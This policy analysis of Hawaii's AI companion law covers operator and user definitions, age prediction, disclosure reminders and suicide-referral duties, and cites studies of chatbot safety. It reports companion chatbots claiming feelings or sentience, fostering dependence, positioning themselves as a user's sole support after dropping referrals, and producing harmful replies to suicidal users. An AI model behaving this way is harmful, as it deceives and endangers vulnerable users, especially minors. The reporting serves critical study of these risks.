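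Tobey and colleagues found that, of the twelve state companion laws, only Hawaii's has no exceptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses. This makes little difference to most businesses, because their chatbots don't meet the law's test. It matters more for wellness apps, which the Computer & Communications Industry Association had listed among the products at risk. An app that remembers a user's moods, asks each morning how they slept and felt, and talks through their worries has all three features. Its developer could argue only that it had designed an interactive diary rather than a relationship, and that argument is weak if the app has a name and a sympathetic voice.

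### Who counts as an operator

An operator is a person who "develops and makes available" an AI companion to the public. The Act sets no minimum number of users or amount of revenue, so a student who releases a free companion app is an operator. A companion that a hospital builds and tests only with its own patients may not be covered, because the hospital has not made it available to the public.

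Earlier drafts, including HD3, used the phrase "develops or makes available". The Hawaii State Legislature's conference report lists the committee's changes in seventeen items, but none mentions the change to this phrase, unless the committee counted it among the "technical, nonsubstantive amendments" in the last item.

The change could matter when one company develops a companion and another offers it to the public. Suppose a California studio builds a companion and licenses it to a Honolulu radio station, which offers it to listeners under the station's name. Both would have been operators under HD3. Under the Act, the studio could argue that it never made the companion available to the public, and the station could argue that it never developed one. New York avoids this problem by defining an operator as anyone who operates or provides a companion.

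A court could close the gap by deciding that the studio made the companion available through the station, or that the station helped develop it by choosing its name, voice and character. The exception for app stores and search engines also offers some support for a broader reading. Under the Act, a store or search engine that "merely provides access" to a companion is not an operator for that reason alone. This exception would be almost unnecessary if an operator also had to develop the companion, and courts generally try not to read a provision in a way that makes it redundant. One could reply that the exception was left over from the earlier wording. A court that reads "and" strictly in the three-part test would also find it awkward to read the same word loosely here.

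The exception covers a store only for distributing other developers' products. Google is not an operator merely because its app store carries someone else's companion chatbot, but it would be one if it developed and released its own.

### When a small firm builds on another company's model

The developer of an AI model is not liable under the Act when a third party uses the model in a companion that violates the Act. If a start-up pays to use an OpenAI model and builds a virtual girlfriend on it, the start-up is responsible under the Act, not OpenAI. OpenAI would not have this protection if it built the companion itself. Developers can still face claims under other laws, because the Act leaves duties under those laws intact.

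Aidgentic, a small automation firm that opposed the bill in February, objected to this arrangement. In a statement filed with testimony from the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, it argued that users can still get around model developers' safeguards despite the billions of dollars spent on them, and that a firm using those developers' models has no technical way to guarantee that they never produce harmful output.

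How much it matters that a company rents its model depends on the duty. A hypothetical three-person firm in Hilo that sells a companion chatbot for lonely retirees could meet two of the duties without access to the inside of its rented model. It could add a filter that looks for messages about suicide and responds with a hotline number, whatever the model would otherwise have written. To keep the chatbot from encouraging violence, it needs to take only "reasonable measures", so one bad reply would not by itself prove a violation.

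Aidgentic's objection is stronger if the firm knows that some of its users are minors. The Act says that an operator must "not allow" a companion to produce output that discourages a minor from leaving. The conference committee added this duty after Aidgentic testified, and it has no "reasonable measures" qualification. Under a literal reading, a single message that discourages a minor from leaving could be a violation, even if the firm had instructed the model not to produce one. The model developer could also change how the model says goodbye in an overnight update, and the small firm would still be responsible.

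The legislature's choice is still defensible, because the firm that builds the companion decides its character, what it remembers and who to sell it to, and the model's developer may know none of this. It might have been fairer to divide the duties between them, for example by requiring model developers to warn their customers about known failures.

Aidgentic builds AI systems for other companies, which raises a different problem. If a client commissioned a companion from Aidgentic and released it under the client's name, Aidgentic would have developed the product and the client would have made it available. Under the literal wording, both companies might escape the liability Aidgentic feared.

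### Who counts as a user

The Act counts people as users only if they have or create an account or profile for the companion. The January draft also counted guests. Google asked legislators to leave them out, and HD1 no longer included them.

The definition of "user" can also affect which services the act covers. An AI companion must simulate a relationship with "a user", and a user must have an account or profile. A service that let everyone chat anonymously might not be an AI companion, however intimate its conversations. Few services could use this loophole in practice, because a companion has to remember people, which means storing information about each one. A court could reasonably call that stored record a profile, even if the person never chose a username.

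Social media companies might also argue that people create accounts to use Snapchat, not My AI. That argument is weak if the same account gives them access to the chatbot. Hawaii's definition, unlike New York's, does not require the user to be in the state.

### When an operator must treat a user as a minor

The Act defines a minor as anyone under eighteen. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted the limit set at thirteen, to match the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. It argued that a sixteen-year-old researching a school project needs a wider range of material than a seven-year-old playing games. That is true, but the Act's rules for minors mainly concern disclosure, sexual content and pressure to keep chatting, so they would do little to limit research for school. A limit of thirteen would also have left out Sewell Setzer III, who was fourteen when he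 died.

An operator's duties to minors begin when it has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. An operator has actual knowledge if a user enters a birth date that makes them fifteen, or if a parent writes to the company to say the user is a minor. The Act does not define reasonable certainty. A user who mentions eighth grade, a curfew and braces is very probably a child, but the Act does not specify how probable is enough or whether anyone at the company must have noticed.

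Tobin and Jaisimha criticized this standard in April, in almost identical words. They argued that an operator that never asks users' ages and ignores signs that they are minors could plausibly claim it was never reasonably certain. They wanted the duties to apply when an operator "should reasonably know" that a user is a minor, so that a company would be responsible for what it could easily have found out.

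In the act's text, certainty describes what an operator has concluded, so an operator that avoids drawing conclusions about a user's age has a defense. That defense is weaker for AI companions than for most services, because a product counts as a companion only if it stores personal information. If the software has saved "is 14, hates gym class" to bring up next week, the company will struggle to claim that it didn't know the user's age. It might still argue that a database entry is not the company's knowledge if no employee has read it.

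Jaisimha proposed a definition of "knows" that would have settled this. It covered any age the user gave in a chat the operator had a right to access, and any age the operator assigned to the user for purposes such as advertising. It also specified that companies would not have to collect new data. This was better than "should reasonably know" because it would have been clearer to apply and just as protective of privacy. However, a company that collected almost no data could still have avoided knowing its users' ages. Tobin instead proposed borrowing a clause from HB 1782 that required "reasonable and proportionate age assurance measures" where a service presented a material risk of harm to minors. Legislators adopted neither proposal.

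The legislature's wish to avoid mandatory identity checks helps explain why. Identity documents are sensitive, and adults would have to hand them over too, because a company can't identify children without checking everyone. These objections don't apply to every kind of age check, though. A company can estimate age from data it already has, as Colorado and Georgia require in some form, and Hawaii's Act doesn't prevent operators from doing this voluntarily.

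### What age prediction systems do

OpenAI's system, for example, works without documents for most people. A model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under eighteen, using the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active and how their use changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person talks about. The prediction can override the birth date the user entered, and it can change later, so an account may move into the teen version after months in the adult one. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teen protections.

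An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can keep using the teen version or prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or ID and that Persona deletes them within seven days. This is less intrusive than checking everyone, but some adults still end up showing identification to use a chatbot normally, which Hawaii's legislators wanted to avoid requiring.

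According to the help page, age prediction "is not perfect". Sherwood News, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the system mistakenly classified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time, which would give them the adult version. The figure came from reporting on OpenAI's plans for an "adult mode", before the teen version launched in August, so the current rate may be different.

Age prediction can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who saw the demand for proof of age as an invasion of privacy. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's system has wrongly flagged "countless" adults' accounts. Neither article gives an error rate, which readers would need to know how reliable a prediction is.

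Suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000 users are minors and that its system catches 88 of them, in line with the 12 percent figure. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 900 adults, or 45 people, only about two-thirds of the 133 flagged accounts would belong to minors. This is a sensible basis for extra caution, but it is hard to call it reasonable certainty that any one flagged user is a minor.

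The Act therefore gives little clarity to operators that use age prediction. A flag on an account may not be enough to trigger the duties, but it creates a record that the state could use to argue that the operator knew. The standard gives companies a reason not to predict ages, since those that never try create no such record. This is roughly what Tobin and Jaisimha had warned about.

Operators can avoid the problem by giving everyone the protections meant for minors. Showing adults a permanent notice that the companion is AI costs almost nothing, but applying the limits on sexual content to everyone would cost some companies much more, because part of their business is selling romantic and sexual conversation to adults.

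## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

The Act requires an operator to tell users that the companion is artificial intelligence if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows or is reasonably certain that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this, even when it is obvious that the companion is artificial.

### The notice for everyone

The general notice must be "clear and conspicuous" and must indicate that the companion is artificial intelligence and not human. The Act does not specify when the operator must give the notice, and it does not require the operator to repeat it. One prominent message before the first chat would probably be enough, but a sentence deep in the terms of service would not be conspicuous.

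Many operators of companion apps will not have to tell adults that they are talking to a machine. A reasonable person would already know this about an app that calls itself an AI girlfriend on its download page. The duty matters more for a companion that texts from an ordinary phone number, sends lifelike selfies and complains about its shift at the hospital. It is harder to say whether the duty applies when an app is clearly labeled but its character says yes to a user who earnestly asks whether she is real. The operator could argue that the label made it clear she was a machine, but the state could argue that her answer was misleading anyway.

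The test also doesn't account for differences between users. The Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs told senators in February that older people, like children, are at higher risk of being deceived by AI that mimics empathy. The Act has a separate rule for minors but not for older people. A confused eighty-year-old who believes his AI companion is a real woman has no right to a notice if most people would realize it is a machine.

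California's companion chatbot law has a similar trigger. The law firm Skadden pointed out in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) that the statute does not explain how to apply it, and suggested that companies might disclose anyway because they could face civil claims. That advice also applies in Hawaii, although companies there have less reason to follow it because the Act does not itself let users sue.

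The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires an operator to notify every user at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Adults in New York get the notice even if they already know the companion is software, while adults in Hawaii may never see one.

### The choice operators have with minors

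For known minors, the Act gives the operator two ways to comply. It can keep a "persistent visible disclaimer" on the screen, or it can show a notice at the beginning of each session and a reminder at least once an hour in a continuous interaction. The reminder must tell the user to take a break and state that the conversation is artificially generated and not with a human.

An operator that chooses the persistent disclaimer never has to send break reminders or mention breaks in the disclaimer, which only has to disclose that the user is interacting with artificial intelligence. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hawaiʻi expected to regulate AI being used by children* (2026) said minors must be shown a disclaimer at the start of the session and every hour, and omitted the option of a persistent disclaimer. The conference committee's summary of its changes also mentions only the hourly disclosure.

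The text of California's law, in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, requires operators both to tell known minors that they are interacting with AI and to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Hawaii's reminders are three times as frequent, but a company can avoid them by putting one line of text at the top of the chat window, which California does not allow as a substitute. Companies that want long sessions have a good reason to choose the line of text, because it doesn't interrupt users.

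### A fifteen-year-old's evening

Suppose a fifteen-year-old opens a companion app at 7:00 p.m. and chats without a pause until 10:00, and the operator knows her age. The table shows what she would see under each option, and what she would have seen under the second option with the three-hour interval in the middle drafts of the bill.

| Time | Persistent disclaimer | Start notice and hourly reminders | Start notice and three-hour reminders (earlier drafts) |
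|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | Disclaimer on screen | Notice that the companion is AI | Notice that the companion is AI |
| 8:00 | Disclaimer still on screen | Break reminder | Nothing |
| 9:00 | Disclaimer still on screen | Break reminder | Nothing |
| 10:00 | Disclaimer still on screen | Break reminder if she is still chatting | Break reminder if she is still chatting |

Under the first option, she sees the disclosure for all 180 minutes but gets no suggestion to stop. Under the second, she gets two reminders, or three if she stays past 10:00. With a three-hour interval, she would have gotten no reminder if she had logged off at 9:55.

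The Act defines neither "session" nor "continuous", so if a user leaves for a forty-minute dinner, the operator has to decide whether she has come back to the same session. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, counted a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity, then repeated the analysis with 60 and 90 minutes. The dinner would end the session under the first threshold but not under the other two.

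A short idle threshold produces more opening notices and fewer break reminders. If an operator ended a session after five idle minutes, a girl who put her phone down for five minutes every fifty minutes would never get a break reminder, even if she spent the whole evening in the app. The law firm Davis Polk found that New York's law also does not specify when one interaction ends and another begins. A Hawaii court might reject a threshold that a company had clearly chosen to keep sessions under an hour, but the text contains no number for the court to use instead.

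### Companions without a screen

A companion that talks through a smart speaker or a stuffed toy has no screen on which to display a disclaimer. Its operator could print one on the device, which would be literally persistent and visible, but a label on the underside of a toy would hardly be clear and conspicuous to a child. The safer course is the second option, in which the companion speaks a notice at the start and a reminder every hour.

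New York's statute expressly allows notices "either verbally or in writing". Hawaii's requires a reminder "appearing" at least once an hour, a word that fits text on a screen better than speech. A court would probably still accept a spoken reminder, since the main duty is to disclose clearly and speech can do that. The bill's history may explain the wording. The January version already contained the visible disclaimer but exempted voice-activated assistants for consumer devices. Legislators later removed the exemption without changing the disclosure clause.

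Phone apps with a voice mode are a more common problem. A teenager may talk to a companion chatbot through earbuds for two hours with the phone in a pocket and not see the disclaimer on the screen. The operator could still argue that it has complied. A spoken reminder would be much harder to miss.

### From one hour to three and back

Every version of the bill allowed either a persistent disclaimer or timed notices. As introduced in January, it required the notices at least every hour. The Senate committees changed this to every three hours in February, and later drafts kept that interval until the conference committee restored the hourly one in April.

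Google argued that a three-hour interval, matching California and New York, would avoid "an unworkable patchwork of laws across the 50 states". The Senate committees broadly accepted this argument.

Uniform rules save companies money, but matching the reminder interval saves them little. A company that reminds minors every hour also satisfies a three-hour rule, so it could use one setting everywhere or change a single number for users in Hawaii. The Senate copied the three-hour interval, which suited companies, but its bill still differs from the New York and California laws. New York requires notices for adults as well as minors, and neither state lets a company replace the timed notices with a permanent disclaimer, an option the Senate kept.

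By April, matching other states no longer necessarily meant requiring disclosure every three hours. Washington had enacted a chatbot law that generally requires disclosure every three hours, but every hour if the operator knows that the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed to minors, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Witnesses told the House committee about the new law on April 1 but did not mention its interval. The conference committee may have had Washington's law in mind, but the Hawaii State Legislature's report on the final draft gives no reason for the change. Google did not mention the interval in its April requests, when the draft still had the three hours it wanted.

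Nobody in this exchange offered evidence that one interval works better than the other. The hourly rule will reach many more chats, since few people chat for three hours without stopping. The benefit of the extra reminders depends on how they affect the people who read them.

### Disclosure, trust and attachment

Disclosure seems to affect people's trust in a chatbot's judgment more readily than their attachment to it. In *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of companion chatbots that used synthetic data, participants rated chatbots on likability, humanlikeness, cognitive trust (roughly, confidence in the chatbot's competence) and affective trust (roughly, feeling emotionally secure with it). Statements in which a chatbot disclaimed or described its AI nature lowered its likability and cognitive trust ratings. *CompanionSim* does not list an effect on affective trust, the rating closest to attachment.

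That finding gives some support to disclosure, because a teenager who trusts a chatbot's judgment less may be slower to take its advice. But the disclaimers in the study came from the chatbot itself, whereas a banner comes from the company and is easier to ignore. Rating a chatbot also differs from confiding in one for six months. The younger half of participants showed no significant response to companionship behaviors overall, so the results may not apply to fifteen-year-olds.

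Experience with AI may affect trust more than wording does. Companionship behaviors lowered women's cognitive trust (regression coefficient of −0.16), while frequent AI use predicted higher cognitive trust (0.51). The coefficients come from different regression models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a line of text may not much change the trust the heaviest users already have.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots. They found that teenagers could know the AI was artificial, which is what a disclaimer would tell them, and still feel obligation, grief, distress or guilt about leaving. They recommended giving users control over a companion's memory, setting boundaries in the relationship and helping users disengage. The study did not test reminders, so a well-timed one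 might still help.

One study offers indirect support for disclosure. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play games over 21 days. Chatting had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships overall. But participants who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends.

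If seeing a chatbot as humanlike increases its influence, a reminder that weakens that impression might reduce the influence. But the study leaves two gaps in this argument. It randomly assigned the chatbot, not how human it seemed, so people whom the chatbot affected more may have come to see it as more human as a result. It also did not test whether a reminder changes that impression, and someone can know that Replika is software and still feel that they are talking to a friend.

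### Time spent, and characters that contradict the notice

The break reminder is meant to affect how long people use a chatbot as well as what they believe about it. The field experiment on chatbot personas did not test reminders, but it found that a relational persona, one built around a relationship with the user, increased the number of sessions by about 7 percent and total time by about 11 percent. Among people who had first come to the platform to socialize, the persona increased the number of exchanges by 17 to 18 percent. An operator could show the hourly reminder and keep such a persona, and the reminder would then have to counteract these effects.

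The character may also contradict the notice by claiming to have feelings. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who often had long conversations with chatbots, some running to tens of thousands of messages within months. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than 50 percent longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience than after other messages, and more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest. These are correlations among unusually heavy users. A chatbot may claim to have feelings because the conversation is already intense, so the claim may not have caused the extra length.

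Even so, the finding shows a weakness in relying on labels. A companion chatbot in Hawaii can tell a fifteen-year-old that it lies awake thinking about her, under a banner stating that it is artificial intelligence, without breaking either disclosure rule. Washington deals with this by requiring reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or otherwise conflicting with the disclosure. Hawaii's legislators dropped a broader ban of that kind in February, and the Act now has one that applies only to users in a crisis.

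### Whether reminders can do harm

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argue that reminders could hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. They made the case in a 2026 commentary in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in part that reminders may not work. Laestadius told The Independent that "the evidence does not currently support" the intuitive idea that people would be less attached if they remembered they were talking to a chatbot. Campos-Castillo added that people may confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them. A reminder could therefore encourage a bullied fourteen-year-old to keep talking.

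Reminders may also cause distress. According to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, people who get support from a chatbot can be saddened by knowing that it isn't human. One user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, told the companion, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". The user felt as though there was no one else. An hourly notice could keep bringing a lonely person back to that thought.

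At the extreme, the two researchers warn, reminders could contribute to suicidal thinking. Campos-Castillo reasons that a user who hears that the companion cannot be reached in this reality may want to leave this reality to join it. A young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message.

This last claim is the weakest. The message shows that a user can form this alarming wish, but not that a reminder prompted it. The argument about sadness is more plausible, but the user who felt sad about venting to an AI already knew what it was. A reminder might make that feeling worse, or it might prompt the person to call a relative. The researchers say that the risk probably depends on the conversation and is greater for someone who came to the chatbot out of loneliness. They want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them, according to Michigan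 State University (2026).

Bores, a New York lawmaker who supports reminders, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. If he is right, a reminder could help even though it tells users nothing new. This is a better argument than the one Laestadius criticizes, but Bores offered no test of it. Hawaii's Act requires reminding users both to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Bores's argument supports the first message more than the second, since a suggestion to take a break would interrupt a chat just as well on its own.

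*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey-based study, recommended making it explicit that a chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care. It found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, especially those who used them intensively. The survey cannot show whether chatbots lowered people's well-being or unhappy people sought them out. The recommendation is a judgment about safe design and was not based on tests of disclosures.

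The State Council on Mental Health took a position between the two sides. It called clear disclosure an important safeguard, particularly for young people, but warned that the difference between a machine and a person may matter less to someone in distress. These two points are consistent only if disclosure helps early, while the user is calm enough to take it in. By the Council's reasoning, a reminder in the middle of a crisis will do little, and what the chatbot says next matters far more. The Council based its position on its members' discussion and reports from other states, and cited no study.

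Disclosure can also be defended on grounds that don't depend on its effects. Imua Alliance argued in its testimony that children and their parents are entitled to be told that a chatbot is not a person. This is a strong reason to tell people once, clearly, and to correct anyone who has been misled, but a much weaker reason to remind a teenager every hour.

Hawaii's two options therefore involve a trade-off that legislators never discussed in their reports. The persistent disclaimer is less likely to upset someone at a bad moment, but it is easy to ignore, as the Young People's Alliance said of disclosures generally. The hourly reminder is harder to ignore, but it may arrive just after a girl has typed that nobody likes her. The Act specifies what the reminder must convey but not its exact words, so an operator can soften it, for example by adding a suggestion to text a friend. The operator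 could also send the reminder early, such as during a lull 40 minutes in, because the Act requires one "at least" once an hour.

A company could test these choices by randomly assigning users to different wordings or timings and comparing how long they stay and how they feel a month later. The annual reports that operators must file will not give Hawaii this information. They may contain only referral counts and protocols on suicide and self-harm, so they will not show which disclosure option each company chose.

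## What operators must do about suicide, self-harm and violence

Under the Act, operators have five duties that apply to users of any age. Some are stricter than others, which matters when a companion produces something dangerous despite the operator's precautions.

| Duty | What the operator must do | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | Adopt a protocol for messages about suicidal ideation or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service | Reasonable efforts to refer |
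| Measurement | Use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm | Unqualified, but names no method |
| Professional care | Not cause or program the companion to indicate that it is designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care | Unqualified, but limited to what the operator causes or programs |
| Posing as human | Keep the companion from passing as a person when a user is seeking or receiving crisis help | Reasonable measures |
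| Violence | Keep the companion from encouraging a user to seriously injure someone else | Reasonable measures |

### The crisis referral

The response protocol applies when a user writes about self-harm or suicidal ideation (thinking about, considering or planning suicide). The referral can be to a hotline, a crisis text line or a similar service. In the United States this is usually 988, the national suicide and crisis line, which takes calls and texts.

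The duty to refer users depends on the message's topic, not on how much danger the user is in. A man who types that he plans to kill himself tonight should get a referral, and on a literal reading, so should a woman who asks how to talk to her suicidal brother. Anthropic's published protocol for Claude, a general assistant, covers both situations, as well as fiction in which suicide is a major theme.

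The Act does not require a companion to ask whether the user is safe, repeat the referral if the user refuses it, or return to the subject the next day. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, points out that "call 988" is not a safety plan. A patient and a clinician write a safety plan together, listing warning signs, coping strategies and people to contact. The primer adds that some people avoid hotlines because they fear being held involuntarily in a psychiatric ward.

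Many people will not follow a referral to a crisis line. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that only a minority of people call a crisis line when they see its details while searching online about suicide. A referral is still worth requiring because it costs operators almost nothing and some people call.

### How software detects a suicidal message

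A companion app can refer someone to help only if it detects signs of risk in what they write. AI companies often use a classifier, a separate program that reads a conversation and estimates how likely it is to involve suicide or self-harm. If the estimate passes a threshold, the app responds, for example by showing a hotline number. A low threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are fine. Researchers measure this trade-off using sensitivity, the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of harmless conversations that it doesn't flag.

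Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner with crisis resources. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they reply, because those models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a system with a second check to separate current danger from past events and figures of speech, such as "I'd rather die than go to gym class". On two sets of written messages, the system caught 88 percent of real cases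 and correctly cleared 94 to 98 percent of the others.

The second check makes clinical sense but fits the Act less well. A user who describes feeling suicidal last year has written a message "regarding suicidal ideation", even if the user is in no danger now, so an operator that screens out past events may skip referrals the Act requires.

Companies that escalate self-harm cases rarely bring in a person who can help. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported these cases to the police or connected users directly with human support, though some sent imminent threats to human reviewers. Hawaii's Act does not require operators to take any of these steps.

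Some messages are almost impossible for a classifier to detect. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who made up a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not trigger.

### What "evidence-based" can mean for chat

The Act does not define "evidence-based", name an approved method or set a minimum accuracy. The best-known clinical tool is the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which grades suicidal thoughts by severity. At the first level, a person wishes to be dead, and at the second, they have thought about suicide in general terms. At the fourth and fifth levels, they have some intention of acting.

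A companion could ask the scale's questions in the chat, or software could estimate a level from what the user has already written. Evidence that the scale works when someone asks the questions does not show that software can infer the answers from messages about other subjects, such as school.

Predicting who will attempt suicide is hard even for professionals. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years. They say that past attempts and self-injury are the most reliable warning signs, but that most AI systems have no access to this history. Companions may have some of it, because the Act's definition covers only systems that keep information from past sessions, which could include a user's mention of an earlier attempt.

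A realistic standard would be to detect suicidal thoughts that users express, using a method that researchers have checked against clinicians' judgments. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests such a filter, made by the health technology company Verily, on 1,800 simulated messages that two clinicians had labeled.

Researchers have also tested VERA-MH, an evaluation of how well a chatbot recognizes and responds to suicide risk. In the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between an AI judge and the clinicians' consensus, according to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026). VERA-MH would help an operator show that its response protocol works, but it measures the chatbot's performance, whereas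 the Act's measurement duty concerns users.

Companies may prefer a looser standard. Under the heading "Evidence-based Methods", Anthropic describes an approach informed by in-house expertise, outside consultation, evidence-based frameworks and industry best practices. The description includes no clinical scale or error rate. If Hawaii accepts a description like this, nearly any operator could comply by writing a similar paragraph. The word "measuring" supports a stricter reading, because an operator that has never checked its method for errors cannot know what it is measuring.

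The Act also doesn't specify whether operators must assess individual users or may estimate how common suicidal thoughts are among all users. Only individual assessments would help determine which users a companion should refer.

The January bill required operators to measure only suicidal ideation, and the conference committee added the risk of self-harm. The addition is useful because many people injure themselves without wanting to die. A system that screened only for suicidal thoughts could miss a teenager who hurts herself to cope with panic.

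### How many referrals would be false alarms

Explicit signs of suicidal planning are rare in any one week, so even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the users it flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In testimony filed with Hayashi's, Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition put the number of such users at 1.2 million. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It called its figures initial estimates that could change materially.

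A companion app may attract more people in distress than a general assistant. Stamatis and colleagues report that clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations on Ash and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, or 1 percent.

Suppose a companion app has a million users in a week, 0.15 percent of them (1,500 people) are at risk, and its detector judges each user once. The Verily filter had a sensitivity of 99.0 percent and a specificity of 99.2 percent on its own test messages. At those rates, the app would refer 1,485 of the people at risk and miss 15. It would also refer 7,988 people who were not at risk, or 0.8 percent of the other 998,500 users. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

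| Users at risk | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct referrals | Missed | False alarms | Share of referrals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 1,485 | 15 | 7,988 | 84% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 9,900 | 100 | 7,920 | 44% |
| 0.15% | 41.9% | 99.9% | about 630 | about 870 | about 1,000 | 61% |
| 0.15% | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1,473 | 27 | about 140,800 | 99% |

The third row uses the rates that Nelson and colleagues found for OpenAI's moderation filter on the same messages. The filter raised few false alarms but missed more than half of the crises, which included abuse and psychosis as well as suicide.

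The last row uses the Verily filter's rates on a harder set of messages from Nvidia, which may better resemble the messages a companion app receives. The harmless messages in Verily's own set were about things like appointments, insurance and lab results, which are easy to tell apart from a suicide threat. People talk to companions about breakups and grief, and those messages are much easier to mistake for a crisis.

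Judging every message separately would produce even more false alarms. At a specificity of 99.2 percent, a user who sent 100 harmless messages would have about a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

The real conversations on Ash fit the second row well. The audit's AI judge flagged 11 of the 600 sampled conversations, and clinicians confirmed six of them, so 45 percent of the flags were wrong. The judge flagged all six real cases, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54 percent.

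A high rate of false alarms is acceptable if each alarm only displays a phone number, but it would be much harder to defend if each one sent a police officer to the user's door. Even so, users who see the same banner every time they mention a bad day may stop reading it. Nelson and colleagues wanted people to review the alerts, partly to avoid burdening users who were not in crisis.

### How chatbots respond in a crisis

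OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Clinicians also found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than with the older GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and OpenAI set the standards for its own product. Outside researchers have since tested newer models.

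General-purpose models now almost always pass the simplest test, which is whether they give a referral when a user discloses suicidal thoughts. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity based on the Columbia scale. The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, and in 99.7 percent of conversations they gave it in their first reply.

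The scripted user then declined outside help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. The researchers tested two versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version always stopped recommending help sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support.

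A chatbot that repeats a referral may still not help the user. Once the user had changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies. The four Claude models asked about it in nearly every reply after a refusal, but rarely repeated the referral. The chatbots asked what was keeping the user from getting help in just 2 percent of the replies that urged it. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

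Common Sense Media (2026) had judged Claude more favorably in March, finding that it "holds firm even when users push back". The results may differ because Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and safety features that a consumer app may add. Either way, one referral would probably satisfy Hawaii's Act, so a companion that dropped the subject after the first refusal could still comply.

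Companion apps did much worse than general assistants in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The study ran 960 conversations with the public versions of Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants. In each conversation, an AI model played one of six suicidal characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, for 20 turns. The companion apps had a crisis referral rate of 5.4 percent, compared with 82.9 percent for the general assistants. They also averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behavior per conversation, compared with 5.0.

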